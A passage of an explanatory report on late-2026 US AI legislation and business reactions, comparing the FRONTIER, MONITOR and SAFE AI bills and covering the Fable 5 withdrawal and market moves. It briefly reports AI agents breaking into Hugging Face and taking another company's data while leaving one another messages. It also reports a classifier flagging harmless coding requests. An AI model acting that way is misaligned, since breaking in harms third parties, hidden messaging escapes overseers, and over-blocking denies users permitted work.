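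Control of the committees will also change. Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Cantwell is in line for it. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Greg Casar told *Reason* in November that he wanted the next Congress to prioritize a ban on recursive self-improvement, which is narrower than the ban on superintelligence he had proposed with Sanders.

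### Three bills in December

The most detailed proposals came after the elections. Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Trahan had also proposed a revised FRONTIER Act. She was still talking to Jay Obernolte, her Republican partner on the July bill, but he had not formally joined the new one.

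All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a "remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act contained a much-criticised preemption clause.

| | OpenAI's requests | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
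|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage on 4 December | Blueprint and September post | Revised bill | Introduced the day before | Discussion draft |
| Sponsors | None | Democrat | Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican |
| Binding safety standards | Common tests; "safety bars" for governments to set | None | Approval required before release | Government-set standards that models must meet |
| Main evaluators | CAISI before release; private assessors periodically | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
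| Power to block a model | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Preempted in June; not discussed in September | Kept | Kept | Kept |

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Outsiders would examine the companies and the government could step in against a dangerous model, but the bill would not set a federal standard for how safe a model has to be. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), which summarizes the July version, gives the full name as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, and that name still fits the revised bill.

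Schiff had written in September that putting independent monitors inside AI companies was one of the most promising ideas, and that only legislation could require every company to have them (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff, 2026). His bill goes further by creating a licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. The licensing system is also very close to what Altman proposed in 2023 and rejected in 2025.

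They nevertheless consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release, and a model would have to meet standards set by the government. The ranking is open to argument. The MONITOR Act requires a licence, so a developer that hears nothing from officials cannot release its model. If officials only had the power to block a release, it could go ahead because the agency was slow or understaffed. If the SAFE AI Act's standards were vague, it could be weaker in practice than Schiff's bill.

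The SAFE AI Act does the most to regulate AI before release, which is when the July break-in occurred. Even a test before internal use might have come too late to prevent the break-in, depending on whether running an evaluation counts as use. Evaluators already working inside the company would at least have had a chance to notice that agents were leaving one another messages.

Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could presumably have sued OpenAI under such a rule without relying only on older laws written for human hackers. The rule would work best with Lehane's proposed written notice, since a victim has to know whom to sue.

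On recursive self-improvement, the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing frontier models. CAISI could also require set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. These provisions come closer than anything else in the three bills to the most ambitious proposal in Lehane's post, which was that governments set bars for when development should slow or stop. However, CAISI might not use these powers. It would also need a measure of capability growth that companies could not easily game, and the laboratories were still debating such a measure that week.

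A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop later models on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill responds to the July statement by AI company employees, which Marks had signed. OpenAI had been asking for shared measurements of this kind since June, and they would be useful under any of the larger bills.

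In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promised civil penalties and called their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. The support of Maloy, a Utah Republican, mattered because she wanted clear rules, an outside check and room for her state to set its own safeguards. Federal preemption had divided Republicans as well as Democrats, and her reasons might appeal to other Republicans who care about states' rights. But her support alone left the proposal far short of a majority, and even further from the votes needed to override a veto.

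The bill's biggest weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. If Trump had signed the bill on 31 December 2026, those measures would have started around the end of June 2028, about three months after OpenAI's target date for a fully automated AI researcher. The government needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, but incident reporting, for example, could start much sooner.

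All three bills would meet Lehane's September condition for support, that a law should materially raise the safety bar. But all three also include a power to stop a model, which OpenAI had left out of its own proposals. OpenAI's endorsement of 15 September covered the independent verifiers in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, so it is weak evidence of the company's view of a licence, government-set standards or the loss of preemption.

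### What had passed by 6 December

None of the three bills had become law. The MONITOR Act had been introduced three days earlier, and the SAFE AI Act was still a draft on which its sponsors were collecting comments. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were working with the committees of jurisdiction, which would normally have to consider the bill before a floor vote. The Accord on Super Intelligence was in effect, but Congress had not passed it, so no court could enforce it as a statute.

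The annual defence policy bill was the most obvious way to pass AI legislation quickly. On 3 December lawmakers were considering adding stricter export controls on AI chips to it and were seeking Trump's approval, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Such controls would affect who can buy the hardware for frontier AI, but would not require OpenAI or anyone else to test a model or report a break-in.

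This Congress ends on Sunday 3 January, which leaves only 18 weekdays from Monday 7 December, not counting Christmas Day and New Year's Day. If members leave on Friday 18 December, they have ten, and the chambers often hold no votes on Mondays and Fridays.

The president's role makes the deadline even tighter. He has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If Congress adjourns for good during that time and he does nothing, the bill dies and Congress cannot override him. With a final adjournment on 18 December, this would apply to any bill that reached Trump after 7 December. OpenAI's request was still waiting for a vote on the weekend of 5–6 December.

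## How businesses that use AI responded

None of the rules OpenAI requested would apply to a company that only buys AI. A bank that uses ChatGPT to summarise documents would not have to publish a framework, hire an auditor or report incidents. Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsors, said the bill focused on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Federal agencies are a partial exception, because under OpenAI's June blueprint they could not run frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised evaluation.

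This probably explains why businesses outside the AI industry said so little about the request. But rules for developers can affect their customers. In June 2026, for example, a government order to one company cut off all users' access to two of its models.

### How developers' duties reach their customers

Mandatory safety rules could affect businesses through their contracts with AI developers. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards, though no law required this. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) admits that the change "carries real costs for us with customers". If Congress made developers monitor their models more closely, several might adopt similar terms, and a hospital with strict confidentiality rules could struggle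 to find a supplier that deletes its data immediately.

Audits could help buyers. Illinois will require large developers to publish a redacted audit report each year. A purchasing department could ask for the report before signing a contract, as many already ask software suppliers for security audits. Buyers would still have to test whether the model gives accurate answers about their own subjects, such as insurance claims, because the report wouldn't show that.

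Lehane's proposed incident notice would apply only if a model got around the victim's own security controls. If a model broke into the developer's servers and read a customer's files there, it would have defeated the developer's controls, so the customer might not be entitled to a notice. A customer that wanted one in that case would have to negotiate it in its contract.

Testing before release could also make customers wait, as most did for GPT-5.6 that summer. A delay is usually easier to cope with than a withdrawal, because the customer can keep using the older model. A company that loses a model already built into its products has to replace it at short notice.

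### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after releasing the two models. The company disabled both for everyone because it could not single out foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates when the models returned.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released for general use | Released to a small group of trusted partners |
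| 12 June | Offline for everyone | Offline for everyone |
| 26 June | Still offline | Government approves access for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted; talks continue on access for other partners |
| 1 July | Back on Anthropic's own services, with cloud platforms to follow | Restored for the approved US organisations |

Customers lost access to Fable 5 for about 19 days, and somewhat longer if they bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services. Bove (2026) rounds this down to two weeks in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

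The loss was probably modest for most businesses, which had had the model for only three days. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in its account of the order, so a company could usually go back to what it had used the week before. Mythos 5 was harder to replace, because its users were looking for weaknesses in their own software and Anthropic considered it better at this than any other model. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, defended the administration's concern about AI and hacking but worried about cutting off people who protect critical infrastructure, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order*.

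Fable 5 was also slightly worse for ordinary programming when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique that had alarmed the government. It did so in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8. The classifier looks like a small example of a problem that five Democratic senators raised in August. They warned that laboratories were "overcorrecting" in response to an opaque process, MeriTalk reported, and that customers might come to see American models as unreliable as a result.

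Customers had little way to foresee the order. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic said that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce that code. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, but the government gave customers little information to check its account against. Almost a week after the order, officials had still not explained it publicly, according to Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*. Duncan also describes an earlier case in which officials were concerned that a South Korean telecommunications company had access to Mythos. They considered export controls but held off after Anthropic ended the company's access.

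Customers might have avoided the June outage under the FRONTIER Act's test of imminent catastrophic risk, because a few minor flaws that other models could find would be very unlikely to meet it. Officials could still have turned to export controls, though. A suspension under the bill could also last longer than the June outage, since a provisional order alone can run for 45 days, more than twice as long. On balance, businesses would probably gain from such a law, because they would at least know what could trigger a withdrawal. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

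### Whether buyers turned to Chinese models

The order immediately raised the concern that customers would move to Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can switch off once a company has downloaded them. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, quotes Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, who expected companies and governments to explore models from outside the United States, including those from Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and Chinese developers, until Washington clarified its criteria. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research called the order "a great move for China".

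Investors seemed to agree. Shares in the Chinese laboratory z.ai rose by more than 30% on the Monday after the order. But z.ai had also just released a new version of its main model, so it's hard to say how much of the rise was due to Anthropic's troubles.

The usage figures are even weaker evidence. Gordon reports that the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models, all came from Chinese companies in the week of the order. But the order arrived on Friday evening, so nearly all of that usage came before it. Price is a simpler explanation. A million tokens of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5, about 14 times as much. DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the leading models, which many buyers may not mind at that price.

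In July a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, published on a U.S. Senate website, cited an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build applications on Chinese models. The letter attributed the trend to cost savings and flexibility. The estimate doesn't show how much start-ups rely on Chinese models, because a start-up can use several models at once. By August Gizmodo was reporting that businesses were choosing cheaper models over Fable 5, and its report emphasised price and early complaints about oversensitive safeguards. Digital Today, a South Korean outlet, connected the change to the June order and reported that more companies were considering Chinese models they had previously ruled out for security or political reasons.

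The order may have sped up a move that had already begun. These figures don't separate the order's effect from the effect of price, and they all predate OpenAI's request.

### Advice to buyers and what they did

Much of the advice companies received after the order was about relying less on a single model. Gartner's *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards’ Sovereign Strategy* told chief information officers that "single-model AI reliance is a fatal liability" and urged them to pay for backups. That seems overstated for an outage in which the supplier's other models kept working. Another Gartner note described the immediate impact as limited but still recommended systems that don't depend on one model. Forrester's *Total Recall* treated the episode as a new kind of supplier risk, which depends on who can turn a model off rather than how good the model is.

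A company can write its software to send requests to any of several models, but two models often answer the same instructions differently, so the company has to test a backup in advance and keep testing it as both models change. An older Anthropic model would have been an adequate backup in June, but would not help if the government restricted Anthropic as a whole. An open-weight model on the company's own computers would keep working in both cases, usually with some loss of quality.

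It is unknown how many companies followed this advice. No company is known to have changed its contracts or suppliers because of OpenAI's September request, and no insurer appears to have announced different terms in response. This isn't surprising, since the proposal never reached a vote. Insurers would have more reason to react to an enacted law, or to insurance claims from break-ins like the one at Hugging Face.

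There also appears to be no published survey of executives about the request. The nearest figure is from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which told a House subcommittee in June that 65% of small businesses worried that fragmented rules would drive up litigation and compliance costs. The Chamber cited the figure in support of a national privacy law, and it does not measure whether small businesses think OpenAI should hire an auditor.

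### What trade associations wanted

From September onward, the main business groups talked mostly about state laws and open-weight models. The Chamber's autumn submissions concerned rules that would bind its members directly. In October, the Chamber told the New York City Council that the council's draft definitions could cover routine software, such as customer service tools, that did not pose the same risks as frontier systems (Tomkowitz, 2026, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*). It also wanted the council to consider whether the bills were necessary now that the state had the RAISE Act.

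The Chamber made a similar complaint about Colorado's rules on automated decisions and chatbots. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), it asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations, and objected that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs. Neither submission was about OpenAI's request. If anything, the Chamber's argument in New York favours a law like the one OpenAI wanted, which would apply to a few developers of high-risk systems and not to ordinary business software.

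Before OpenAI's request, the Business Software Alliance (BSA) set out its position on frontier models in a letter to Senators Cruz and Cantwell dated 10 July. BSA (2026) wanted each company's duties to match its role. The developer knows how it trained the model, an integrator knows how it changed the system around the model, and the business that deploys it knows how people use it. BSA accepted that safety rules might be appropriate for models posing serious national security risks, if Congress defined those models by both a high computing threshold and a test of their capabilities. It also wanted federal law to override state rules on both the development and use of AI, a much broader preemption than the one in OpenAI's blueprint.

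BSA represents OpenAI and Microsoft as well as many companies that build products on other firms' models. Its letter nevertheless differed from OpenAI's request two months later. BSA wanted any incident reporting to be narrow and gave the theft or unauthorised modification of a model's weights as an example. A rule limited to that example would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents took another company's data. Many of BSA's members could become victims of a similar break-in, so they might gain more from OpenAI's proposed notice than from the narrower rule. BSA sent its letter 11 days before OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face incident.

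Industry groups had also disagreed about the June draft that became the FRONTIER Act. BSA (2026) called it "credible and substantive" and asked for a say on thresholds, audits and reporting. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed it.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, focused on preemption. In November 2025 its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that was extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumption about how much state laws slow businesses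 down. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of very little use for judging the cost of three laws that apply to a handful of frontier developers.

CCIA's side was losing the argument. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and by late November 2026 even the FRONTIER Act was moving away from preemption. Two days after the elections, another technology group, Chamber of Progress, asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). This request was closer to OpenAI's than anything from CCIA, although OpenAI wanted the current Congress to act and Chamber of Progress was addressing the one that takes office in January.

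### Nvidia and the defence of open weights

Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry, had reason to be wary of any rule that slowed training. In early September, days before OpenAI's request, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned foreign ministers against fear-driven messages about AI. He told them "the worst outcome" was "that you don't take advantage of it", according to Axios. He was talking about the general mood, not about testing or audits. Nvidia later agreed to outside audits under the White House accord.

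The most specific policy position in the business response was on open weights. Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argued that customers want to control their own data and avoid being locked into one provider. AI News (2026) counted two dozen signatories on 24 July, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Dell and Hugging Face. Some signatories sell open models or the hardware to run them, but the argument had become stronger since the June outage.

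In August, BSA made the same case in *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026), which describes companies that combine proprietary and open models. On 2 December, it urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across industries (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). Lehane had also defended open weights in his September post, so businesses and OpenAI agreed on this in principle. They might still disagree about a particular bill, for example over safeguards that must keep working after a model is released.

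### The fall in AI shares on 14 September

Shares in AI companies fell on Monday 14 September, five days after OpenAI's request. The Nasdaq Composite lost 147 points, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). It closed down 0.56% and the S&P 500 closed down 0.48%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Chipmakers fell much more, with Nvidia closing down 3.3%, AMD 4%, and the memory makers Micron and Sandisk about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

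Shares in several of the chipmakers' biggest customers rose. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were each up between 1% and 2% that morning, Roytburg (2026) reported in Fortune's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained that if progress slowed, these companies could stop building data centres and profit from the ones they had. But he doubted that a slowdown was happening, since no laboratory had announced a moratorium on training.

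The fall can't be taken as investors' judgment of OpenAI's request to Congress, which had already been public for two full trading days. The news that weekend was Amodei's call to slow down and Altman's support for it. Altman also confirmed that OpenAI had postponed its share sale to 2027. On the day of the fall, Brent crude settled above $105 a barrel, the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds reached 5.38%, and traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that Wednesday at 88%.

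Analysts can partly correct for this by subtracting the move they would expect from the overall market. If Nvidia normally moves twice as much as the S&P 500, for example, the market would account for about one percentage point of its 3.3% fall. The remaining 2.3 points would still combine the reactions to Amodei's essay, Altman's reply, the prospect of government limits and any other news about chips. An analyst could isolate the effect of one proposal only if it were the only important news at the time, which was not the case on 14 September.
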